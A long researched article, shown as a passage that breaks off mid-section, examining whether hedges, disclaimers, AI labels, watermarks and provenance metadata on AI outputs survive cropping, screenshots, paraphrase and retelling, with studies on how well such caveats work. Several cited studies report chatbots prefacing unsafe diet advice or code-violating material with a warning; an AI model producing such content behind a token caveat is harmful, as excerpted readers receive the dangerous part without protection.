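# Do caveats in AI outputs still protect anyone once the content is excerpted?

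## What counts as a caveat in an AI output, and what does excerpting do to it?

A caveat is any signal that a reader should limit how far they trust a piece of content, or what they use it for. AI outputs come with many of them. A chatbot might write "may" instead of "will", or add that its answer is not medical advice. The app might show a small notice that the answer may contain mistakes, and a social network might label a picture as AI-generated. Readers need these signals because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write false statements as fluently as true ones.

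People often crop AI outputs, take screenshots of them, paste one sentence into a message, or have another AI system summarise them. An excerpt is any part or version of an output that circulates without the whole, and a downstream reader is someone who sees the excerpt but never saw the original. A caveat can help that reader only if the excerpt includes it.

The problem is older than chatbots. In 2021 Google's search engine answered a query about seizures with a featured snippet, a box above the results that quotes a web page as a direct answer. The snippet quoted a hospital's list of things not to do but left out the "do not", so each prohibition read as a step to follow. Robertson, in *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, called this the "precise opposite of good advice". Restraining someone during a seizure can injure either person, and an object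 in the mouth can lead to a bite injury or choking, according to Medical Xpress' *What to know about epilepsy and providing first aid during a seizure* (2023). The hospital's advice was sound, and the error came entirely from where the software cut it. A year later Pandu Nayak, a vice-president for search at Google, conceded that the company's new accuracy checks would not have caught the error, and said the remedy was to make the algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context".

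### The kinds of caveat and where they sit

A hedge is a word or phrase inside a claim that lowers its certainty. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental-health cases to 41 language models and collected 35,055 answers. A clinician asking about obsessive-compulsive disorder tended to get a drug and a dose, while a patient got wording such as "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic", followed by the condition that earlier treatment had only partly worked. The "sometimes" and the condition are part of the sentence, so anyone who wants to remove them has to rewrite it.

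A warning names a specific danger in using or believing the content. For example, patients who asked the same models about anxiety and got an answer mentioning benzodiazepine sedatives might also read that "tolerance and dependence develop quickly". A warning usually has its own clause or sentence, close to the advice it concerns.

A disclaimer is a separate statement that limits what the content can be used for or who is responsible for it. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, a study of chatbots reading children's hip X-rays, gives a typical example: "As an AI, I cannot provide a medical diagnosis." Disclaimers tend to appear at the start or end of an answer, where they are easy to cut.

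Chatbots also give referrals, such as "you should see your doctor about this". A referral is a caveat because it tells the reader not to act on the answer alone, but it doesn't say that the model is unqualified. Researchers disagree about whether to count referrals as disclaimers, and this explains much of the conflict between their published figures.

The remaining kinds of caveat are separate from the wording of the answer. A standing interface notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", appears near the box where the user types, whatever the answer is, and is not copied along with the answer. An AI label is a visible notice that AI made or altered the content, such as a tag that a social network puts beside a picture someone made with a chatbot. Google has a version for advertisements that reads "AI Disclosure: Ad created or edited with AI", as Schwartz (2026) reported in December in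 *Google AI Disclosure*.

A watermark is a mark in the content itself, either visible to people or detectable only by software. Google's Gemini puts a hidden one, called SynthID, into the pixels of the images it generates. Provenance metadata is information in a media file about how it was made. OpenAI adds this metadata to ChatGPT images using C2PA, an industry standard for signed statements of a file's origin. The metadata is separate from the picture data, and viewers see it only if a program displays it.

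The effect of excerpting depends mostly on whether a caveat is attached to the content or built into it. An attached caveat can be removed while the rest of the content stays intact and readable. Disclaimers, interface notices, platform labels, metadata and most warnings are attached. A built-in caveat is part of the claim or image, so removing it means rewriting the claim or visibly damaging the image. The hospital's "do not" was evidently a heading over its list, which made it an attached caveat. If every line had begun with its own "do not", the same cut would have done little harm.

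Chatbots often write in the hospital's format. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a study of how models answer people with signs of an eating disorder, describes replies that open with a warning or a recommendation to see a specialist and then give diet advice that is often unsafe. *TenetBench* (2026) uses tasks that conflict with professional codes of ethics. Of 551 answers that carried a warning without a refusal, 400 still contained the material that broke the code. An excerpt can drop the warning from such an answer and leave the objectionable part fully usable.

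### What each form of excerpting removes

A crop cuts away part of a picture or page. A screenshot saves whatever is on the screen as a new image file. Someone may also copy a sentence, paraphrase it, or ask an AI system to summarise the whole answer. Re-uploading means posting the same file elsewhere. The table gives the default result of each action, assuming that nobody tries to keep or remove the caveat. Its entries are deductions from where each caveat sits.

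| Form of excerpt | Hedge | Disclaimer, warning or referral in its own sentence | Interface notice | AI label added by a platform | Watermark | Provenance metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Stays if its sentence is in the frame | Goes unless in the frame | Goes | Goes | A mark in the corner goes; a hidden one may stay | Depends on the editing software |
| Screenshot | Stays | Stays if on screen | Stays if on screen | Stays if on screen | A visible mark stays; a hidden one may | Goes |
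| Copied sentence | Stays | Goes | Goes | Goes | Too little text to detect one | Goes |
| Paraphrase | At risk | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| AI summary | At risk | At risk | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Re-upload of a file | Stays | Stays if part of the picture | Stays if part of the picture | Goes unless the new platform adds one | A visible mark stays; a hidden one usually does | Depends on the platform |

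No kind of caveat survives every form of excerpting. A hedge survives any mechanical copying but may be lost when a person or a model rewrites the sentence. The usual result is certainty inflation, a change in wording that makes a claim sound more certain than it did in the source. Metadata has roughly the opposite weakness, since it may survive an edit to the file but not a screenshot. The screenshot row also slightly overstates how well a closing disclaimer survives, because a long answer does not fit on a phone screen and the last paragraph is seldom the part worth sharing.

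Most of these losses don't require bad intent. People forward the sentence that answers the question, and Google's snippet software was built to be helpful. But some people remove caveats deliberately, as when a seller crops the AI label off a fake photograph, or someone deletes "this is not legal advice" so that a letter looks like a lawyer's. Putting the caveat inside the part people want to copy helps with careless copying, because those people have no objection to it and will carry it along. Better wording only slows down a little someone who wants the caveat gone, since they can retype the sentence, so the remaining remedies are detection and the law.

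Sometimes the caveat is already missing when the publisher displays the content, before any reader excerpts it. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, reported in October that some of Google's AI search summaries lacked the "AI Overview" label on desktop but still had it on mobile. Even a complete, unaltered screenshot of those desktop results would show no label.

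### Whom a caveat might protect

Four parties have something at stake. The user asked the question and sees the answer in full context. The downstream reader sees only what was excerpted. The person the content is about may never see any of it. If a chatbot writes that a named teacher "may have" faced a complaint, the teacher's reputation depends on whether other people read the "may" and take it seriously. The company that runs the model has an interest in limiting its liability.

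The same caveat can serve one of these interests without serving the others, so the question "does it protect anyone?" can have up to four answers for a single caveat. A notice at the bottom of the app might help the company in a dispute with a user who saw it, even if every screenshot in circulation leaves it out, but it does nothing for the downstream reader or the teacher.

### How often models attach caveats at all

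Excerpting can remove a disclaimer only if the model wrote one, and medical disclaimers became rare in the models tested by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They took 500 questions that patients had put to search engines, 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They sent each question three times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise. The 2022 model included such a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. With 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin), the reported average fell from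 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

The fall in the text answers is large, but the starting point is thin. It rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which disclaimed in 80.7% of its mental-health answers and in 0.3% of those on medication safety. The years are release years. Sharma and her co-authors ran every test between February and April 2025, through the interface that programmers use, so the notices in the consumer apps played no part. The image figure for 2025 is also hard to square with the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash disclaimed on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and a simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%. (The same check on the text answers does give 0.97%.)

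The definition of a caveat matters most, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a physician. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and their results do not suggest a decline. They sent 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025 and graded the strongest caveat in each of the 908 answers, on a scale from none to an urgent referral. In 97% of answers the model told the person to consult a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Grok 3, which appears in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first but gave explicit or urgent referrals in 89% of its answers in the second. Because the second study recorded only the highest grade in each answer, its data do not show how many referrals also came with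 a disclaimer.

In November 2026, Flathers and colleagues reported separate counts of referrals and not-a-doctor disclaimers in the same answers: 85% contained a referral and 11% contained a disclaimer. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer less than 2% of the time. The 85% may be somewhat high because an AI judge did the counting, and in a validation sample it found referrals in 85% of answers while human coders found them in 74%. Still, referrals are clearly common, and disclaimers are rare in most models.

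It is less clear whether disclaimers are in steady decline. Qwen 3.5 Plus, a recent Chinese model, included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, and there was no consistent pattern by developer or generation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the 80.7% figure, included one in only 12% of its answers to people describing their own condition. The form of the question probably matters a lot, perhaps as much as the model's release year.

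The models also gave referrals more often to patients and caregivers, in 95% of answers, than to clinicians asking about the same case, in 66%. Clinicians got doses far more often. In the obsessive-compulsive disorder cases, the models gave a dose with 80 of 211 mentions of the antipsychotics to clinicians and 4 of 82 to everyone else. This is sensible within one conversation, but an answer written for a psychiatrist can end up as a screenshot in a patients' forum, where readers get the dose without the referral the model would have given if they had asked it themselves.

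Two other studies from 2026 suggest that disclaimers are often missing in particular settings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten chatbots on back pain in an ordinary web browser, and counted referrals as disclaimers. They found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but in only 14 of 50 answers about medical images. Four chatbots went from 84% or more to zero, but there were only five image cases, all chosen to be difficult, so the size of the overall drop means little. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, graded 25 models on simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. The median model met 8.3% of the disclaimer criteria and the best met 84.6%, so a deployed model can evidently write disclaimers. It is less certain that the others should, because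 a template had put a disclaimer criterion into every conversation and the clinicians agreed only weakly with one another about whether answers met it.

Specific warnings are far more common than general disclaimers. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports warnings in 94.2% to 99.2% of the exercise plans from three models. In the mental-health answers, 539 of the 541 that mentioned a benzodiazepine included a dependence warning, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. This helps slightly with excerpting, because a warning about one drug is likely to be closer to the drug's name than a disclaimer at the end of the answer is.

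### Health warnings in Google's AI Overviews

Where a company displays a caveat can matter as much as whether the caveat exists. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places at or near the top of its search results, reach more than two billion users a month, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory's investigation for the Guardian, found no disclaimer where users first see medical advice. Users had to click "Show more" and read to the end. There, according to the version in the Irish Examiner, Google stated in a smaller, lighter font that the text was "for informational purposes only" and that "AI responses may include mistakes". Sonali Sharma, who led the study of declining disclaimers, told the newspaper that an instant summary reassures people and so discourages them from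 clicking further.

Google did not dispute the placement, but replied that the summaries frequently mention seeking medical attention in their own text, when appropriate. That is a fair defence against excerpting, since most screenshots of a summary will include a referral in its second sentence. Almost none will include the disclaimer behind the button, even if nobody crops them. Google's statement that its health information "isn't medical advice" is further away still, on a help page. Google has since withdrawn AI Overviews from some medical searches, but not all.

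### A basic calculation

*The Transparency Trap*, an experiment with disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI answers, starts from older research on warnings, in which a reader has to notice a warning, understand it and then act on it (*The Transparency Trap* (2026)). Excerpting adds a condition before all of these, because the warning has to be there. If one folds understanding and acting into a single effect, the average protection for the people who see an excerpt is:

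average protection = survival rate × share who notice × effect on those who notice

The survival rate is the share of circulating copies that still include the caveat. In an invented example, one user sees a chatbot's false claim with its caveat, and 10,000 other people each see one copy of a screenshot. The caveat remains in 20% of the copies, everyone who sees one of those copies notices it, and noticing it lowers belief in the claim by 12 percentage points. The average protection among the 10,000 is then 0.20 × 1 × 12 = 2.4 points, a fifth of what the user got. That average combines 2,000 viewers who get the full 12 points with 8,000 who get none.

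The calculation generously assumes that everyone who could see the caveat notices it. If half of them overlook it, the average falls to 1.2 points. The calculation also assumes that every copy has the same number of viewers, which is rarely true online. If five copies circulate and one keeps the caveat, the survival rate is still 20%. But if that copy gets only 100 of the 10,000 views, the average is 0.12 points even when everyone who could see the caveat notices it, so a survival rate that ignores audience size overstates the protection twentyfold.

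The formula also assumes that readers who see no caveat are no worse off than if caveats did not exist. This assumption can fail because of what psychologists call the implied truth effect, in which people believe unlabelled false items more when other false items carry warnings, presumably because they take the missing warning as a sign that somebody has checked. If the effect raised belief by one point (again an invented number) among the eight thousand viewers without a caveat, the average protection in the original example would drop from 2.4 points to 1.6.

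## How well do caveats work on people who see them?

Excerpting can only remove protection that the caveat was providing. In the invented screenshot example, that protection was 12 percentage points for anyone who noticed the caveat. Researchers have measured the real effect many times, though more often with caveats added by someone else, such as a fact-checker's warning or a platform's label, than with those that chatbots write. The measured effects range from no change to a cut of about a quarter in people's belief. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much the caveat tells the reader about the particular item.

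### Fact-checkers' warnings

Some social networks put warnings on posts that professional fact-checkers have judged false. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments on such warnings with 14,133 people in the United States. Participants saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. In ten experiments they rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other eleven they said how likely they would be to share them. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

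Both figures are relative to the group that saw no warnings. If 40 people in 100 would have believed a headline, a 27.6% cut leaves about 29, a fall of 11 percentage points. If only ten would have believed it, the same cut stops fewer than three people from believing it. How much protection an excerpt can lose therefore depends on how believable the claim was to begin with.

The warnings reduced belief and sharing even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand measured that distrust with an eight-question scale, which they had first validated on a separate sample of 1,000 people. Among people with no trust in fact-checkers at all, belief fell by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Among the lowest quarter on the scale, belief fell by about 20%, according to Reynolds (2024) in *Fact checks work*. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists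 several possible reasons. Someone can doubt fact-checkers in general and still accept that one headline is false, or may worry about looking foolish for sharing it. A warning may also prompt people to look harder at the headline, which could work even if they don't trust whoever issued the warning.

The sharing results reflect what people said they would do, and behaviour on real platforms may differ. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a flagged post decide against it when they see the warning. That figure is much larger, but it has no comparison group, and some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. Maldita.es is also a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in whether warnings work.

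Few caveats in AI outputs resemble these fact-checkers' warnings, which tell the reader that somebody has checked a particular item and found it false. A company can't say that about a chatbot's answer without checking it, and if it found the answer false, it would do better to correct it. So 27.6% is probably close to the most an ordinary AI caveat could achieve.

### AI labels on pictures

An AI label usually tells readers only how the content was made. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested what difference that makes in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a small banner label under the image. They first said whether they would share,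 like or comment on the post. After an unrelated task to distract them, they rated how much they believed its main claim.

Across all the labels, belief fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 moves the average person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile, so many people who were shown a label still believed the post more than many who were not. Some respondents admitted they had missed the banner at first glance, so the effect on people who noticed it is probably larger. Because the averages already include people who missed it, multiplying them by the share who notice in the earlier formula would adjust for those people twice.

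The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27, although only the gap between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically significant. Labels in the second experiment described the process ("generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered"), cautioned that the image "could mislead people", or did both. The AI wording did at least as well as the caution, with average effects of 0.18 and 0.14. A label that combined the two lowered belief by 0.34, the largest drop in either experiment. It seems safest to conclude that a label should name both the process and the danger, since the case for preferring one is weak.

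People's willingness to share the post changed less. Across all labels, intentions to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. With the plain "AI-generated" label, they fell by 0.04 and 0.07, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Wittenberg and colleagues note that accuracy is only one reason people share things. A striking picture may be just as funny, or just as relevant to someone's politics, after they learn that AI made it. The plain label also gives no reason not to share the picture. In the first experiment, respondents rated it less helpful than the other three labels for judging whether the content was true, though most of that gap disappeared in the second.

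The plain label, which is close to what several large technology companies use, makes viewers a little more sceptical of the picture but barely discourages them from forwarding it. The people who receive it may get it without the label.

### AI labels on arguments

A label on a written argument can inform readers without changing their conclusions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They chose topics on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages had a fair chance of persuading readers. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.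 All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. In the group with the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the text, compared with 31% in the group without a label. Yet the two groups changed their views by almost the same amount, differing by 0.11 points with a margin of error of just under two points either way. The study was large enough to make a reduction the size of the fact-checkers' effect, about 2.7 points, unlikely. The label also had no detectable effect on judgements of accuracy or on willingness to share.

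A third experiment gives a result between these two. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults. They used a panel recruited at random from postal addresses, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels most studies use. Participants read an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report, next to a round "AI" icon. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but did not change support for it.

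Much of the conflict can be explained by what the reader relies on. A photograph of an event persuades because it looks like a record, and once the viewer knows that AI made it, the claim may have no support left. An argument for paying athletes contains reasons, which a reader can weigh whoever wrote them. A label should therefore reduce belief in a factual claim that depends on its source but have little effect on an argument that gives its own reasons. Wang and colleagues found roughly this within one sample, where perceived accuracy fell but policy support didn't change. They suggest that policy support reflects stable political leanings, which one article doesn't shift. That explanation fits basic income well enough, but it fits the American study badly, because the messages there moved people by almost ten points and the label still made no difference.

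The distinction between fact and argument leaves one discrepancy unexplained. Gallegos and colleagues found no change in perceived accuracy, but Wang and colleagues did. Sample size is unlikely to be the whole reason, since a 4% effect would have been four points on the American scale, and the researchers had recruited enough people to detect three points on their main measure. The phrase "expert AI model" is a more likely explanation, because it is at least as much a recommendation of the text as a warning about it. The studies also differ in country, recruitment and topic, and none of the three directly compared pictures with text or facts with arguments.

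A fall in belief may not count as protection if the content is accurate. Every image in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so more doubt was an improvement. But Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, and a reader gains nothing by trusting an accurate text less because of its label. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about their own result.

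These labelling experiments date from 2023 and 2024, when generative AI was much less familiar. About half of the British participants who answered a question about it had heard little or nothing of it. Participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI marked the labelled article down less, by 0.16 points. If familiarity weakens the label's effect, the same label might have a smaller effect today.

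### Warnings that people believe and still disregard

Deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did, allow a harsher test of caveats because a warning about one can be unambiguous. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute, apparently secret video in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses that somebody saw her eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Afterwards, everyone said whether they thought the person was guilty and explained why in their own words. The first two experiments also had a control group, who watched a version in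 which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake without a warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake with a specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Warned, and convinced that the video was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
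| Confession inaudible | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

In the second experiment the warning removed about half of the video's influence, taking the share from 86.5% to 47.1% when 10.4% was the floor. Accepting the warning made surprisingly little further difference. Of the 52 warned people in the first experiment who agreed that the video was fake, 28 still found the official guilty on the strength of it. (The 44.7% in the table also includes people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

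These percentages may be too high. Only 34 to 75 people received the specific warning in each experiment. More seriously, the official is fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have judged him as they would a film character, who is guilty in the plot even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although none of the written explanations suggested such confusion.

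A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had similar results in two experiments with 1,250 people each in Britain. Participants first read a 399-word account of a hit-and-run crash, in which a local politician appears only to complain about the state of the road. Most then watched a deepfake witness name him as the driver. The warning, which stayed on screen for at least five seconds, described the content as "likely to be false". It lowered ratings of his guilt in both experiments, but people who saw it still rated him guiltier than those who had read only the written account. In one condition, a voiceover added that the witness had past fraud convictions, but this and the warning together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

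Spearing and colleagues suggest that when a warning rules out the only suspect without offering another, readers tend to fall back on the original accusation because they still want to know who drove the car. If this is right, a warning that a claim is false should work less well than a correction that supplies the true answer. Most caveats on AI outputs don't supply a replacement answer.

A deepfake can damage the reputation of the person shown even when viewers don't believe it. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. It used deepfakes of real politicians, which avoids the problem of using an invented official. One made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the people who stormed the Capitol.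 Most viewers found the video hard to believe, and a fact-check straight afterwards made them believe it even less. Their opinion of Pelosi still fell, and the fact-check did not restore it. The same happened with a Dutch politician. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. So a caveat can convince viewers that content is false and still not fully protect the person it is about, at least in the short run.

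In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning that deepfakes exist did not make people more likely to think the video they saw was one. It still lowered their judgements of guilt for both the genuine footage and the deepfake, so it made people more doubtful without helping them tell the two apart.

### Notices and hedges in chatbot answers

That problem is more serious for chatbots, because many of their answers are right. A useful caveat would make people reject the wrong answers and keep the correct ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance, as opposed to overreliance, which is following wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a notice makes the user throw out ten answers at random. On average, the user avoids two errors and loses eight correct answers. Overreliance has fallen, but the user is worse off unless following a wrong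 answer does much more harm than losing a correct one.

The standing notice in ChatGPT may not achieve even that. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), 186 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed three cases that could plausibly be either of two conditions. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other condition. Some saw it with a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle errors by AI advisers. It reports that the notice did not change how far the students followed the advice, and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it considered.

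This is probably because the same notice appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. People who see a screenshot with the notice cropped out probably lose very little, since it did little for the original user. General warnings might still help when combined with specific corrections. In an earlier study that Spearing and colleagues describe, telling people that generative AI can make errors did not by itself reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article, but the warning followed by a specific correction eliminated that influence.

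More visible measures have had mixed results. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions from the American law school admission test and on estimating numbers from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and advice that left people to work out the answer themselves. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. In some conditions, participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

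Hedges have an advantage over standing notices because a model can include them in some answers and leave them out of others. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedges in a simulated search engine that answered medical questions. Some of its incorrect answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but ...", and others expressed it impersonally. The researchers found that the first-person wording can lower people's reliance on the answer.

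Lower reliance helps if the model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, because readers can then tell which answers to doubt. If it hedges everything, its hedges are no more useful than the notice at the bottom of the app. Blanchard and colleagues cite two results that support this. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, users' confidence in the answers came closer to the model's real accuracy. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people which kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong, and this helped them catch its errors in three areas.

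More detail about uncertainty doesn't always help, though. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested the effects of showing people uncertainty at three levels of an AI answer: individual tokens (words or parts of words), the relations it asserted, and the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at spotting errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. When a page has many careful markings, readers might also reasonably assume that the unmarked words are safe to trust.

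### What people remember

A reader who notices a caveat and believes it may still forget it. Psychologists call one form of this the sleeper effect. Someone sees a persuasive message together with a reason to doubt it, such as a warning label, and at first the doubt makes the message less persuasive. Over time, the person still remembers the message but no longer connects it with the reason for doubt, so the message becomes more persuasive than it was on the first day. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) applies the sleeper effect to warnings on fake news. According to its subtitle, these warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time".

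The effect needs particular conditions. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, which pooled the results of earlier experiments, found that persuasion grew over time when the message and the reason to doubt it had both made a strong impression at the start. A caveat that never lowered belief therefore can't cause a rebound when people forget it. Persuasion grew more when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after it. AI caveats commonly come after the message, either as a disclaimer at the end of a chatbot's answer or as an AI label under a published article, as in the British experiment.

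A caveat's position may matter because of how people store what they read. *The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes that information about a source's credibility becomes part of the reader's picture of events if it arrives early, but is stored as a separate item with only a temporary link to the story if it arrives late. The paper predicts that after 45 minutes this link will no longer affect people's judgements. A caveat at the start of an answer should therefore influence readers for longer than the same caveat at the end.

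Some evidence, however, suggests that a blunt "this is false" may be memorable enough to last. People tend to find a statement truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports that when the first encounter came with a cue that the statement was false, people on average judged the repeated statement less true than a new one. In the experiment with the Pelosi video, the harm faded over the week, whereas a sleeper effect would have made it grow.

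Most hedges are less blunt than a warning that a statement is false, which is the main thing a reader learns about that statement. If the reader forgets a "may", the sentence they remember still sounds like the original. Readers can also forget that a chatbot wrote it. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes this as source dissociation, in which people remember a statement but not where they met it, and may credit it to a better source.

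Retelling can therefore remove a caveat even when nobody crops the text or means to mislead. Someone who reads on Monday that a supplement "may help some people with mild symptoms" might tell a friend on Friday that it helps. The memory experiments measured what people later believed but did not record what they told others, so how often this happens can only be inferred. When it does happen, a label or watermark on the original can't restore the caveat, because it was lost before anyone copied the text or file.

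## How often do caveats survive when people quote, crop and repost?

People can drop a caveat even when they retell something immediately after hearing it. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some of them listened to a one-minute economic forecast and then recorded a voice message passing it on. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded, for example by adding hedges or changing the speaker's credentials. They paid people for faithful retelling. Nearly all the messages included the prediction, but only about a third included anything about its reliability. Longer messages were no more likely to mention reliability, and fewer than 30% of the longest tenth did, though these were about as long as the originals.

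Other participants then heard either an original forecast or a retelling. Switching from the unreliable version to the reliable one raised the forecast's perceived reliability by 1.18 standard deviations among those who heard the originals, but by only 0.12 among those who heard retellings, a loss of 91%. The loss for the prediction itself was 34%. If a third of the retellings had conveyed the reliability in full, the loss would have been about two-thirds, so many of the surviving mentions were probably too vague to help. The gap was smaller when pay depended equally on both kinds of information, with losses of about 70% for reliability and 30% for the prediction. In a revised version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) describe reliability as lost "more than twice as much" as the claim, down from about three times in the earlier version.

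The speakers could still recall how reliable the forecast was when the researchers asked them afterwards, and on average they thought this was as important to pass on as the prediction, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. A reminder on the recording screen to communicate both eliminated the gap. People who forward a chatbot's answer rarely get such a reminder, though an app could show one when they press the share button.

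The wording of caveats may be part of the problem. In a large collection of British conversations, statements about reliability were about 40% more similar to one another than the claims themselves were, because phrases like "maybe" fit any subject. Graeber and colleagues think this similarity makes statements about reliability harder to recall. A caveat specific to its subject, such as "tested only in mice", might therefore be easier to remember, but the experiments didn't compare specific caveats with generic ones.

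The "4% rule", a well-known piece of advice on retirement savings, began as a descriptive finding in a 1994 paper, whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later expressed surprise at how quickly people had dropped his caveats. Careful professionals can also drop caveats in writing. According to a RAND study that Graeber and colleagues cite, officials dropped several qualifiers from the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons when they turned it into an executive summary.

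### From press release to news story

The fullest evidence on written text comes from health journalism, where researchers can compare a press release with the news stories based on it. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders. The offices sent the researchers 312 press releases before issuing them, and the researchers found 2,257 resulting news stories.

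The trial was about claims of cause and effect. An observational study can show that people who drink wine get cancer more often, but it can't establish that wine is the cause, whereas an experiment often can. One intervention reworded the headline and main claim to match the evidence. It built a hedge into claims from observational studies, such as "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" or "is associated with", and kept the direct "increases" for experimental findings.

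The other intervention added a separate statement about whether the study could show causation. For observational studies, this was a caveat that the design could not show it, while for experiments it explained why the design could. Each release was randomly assigned to get one intervention, both or neither. Releases that got neither received an irrelevant suggestion, such as changing "beverage" to "drink". Press officers could reject any suggestion.

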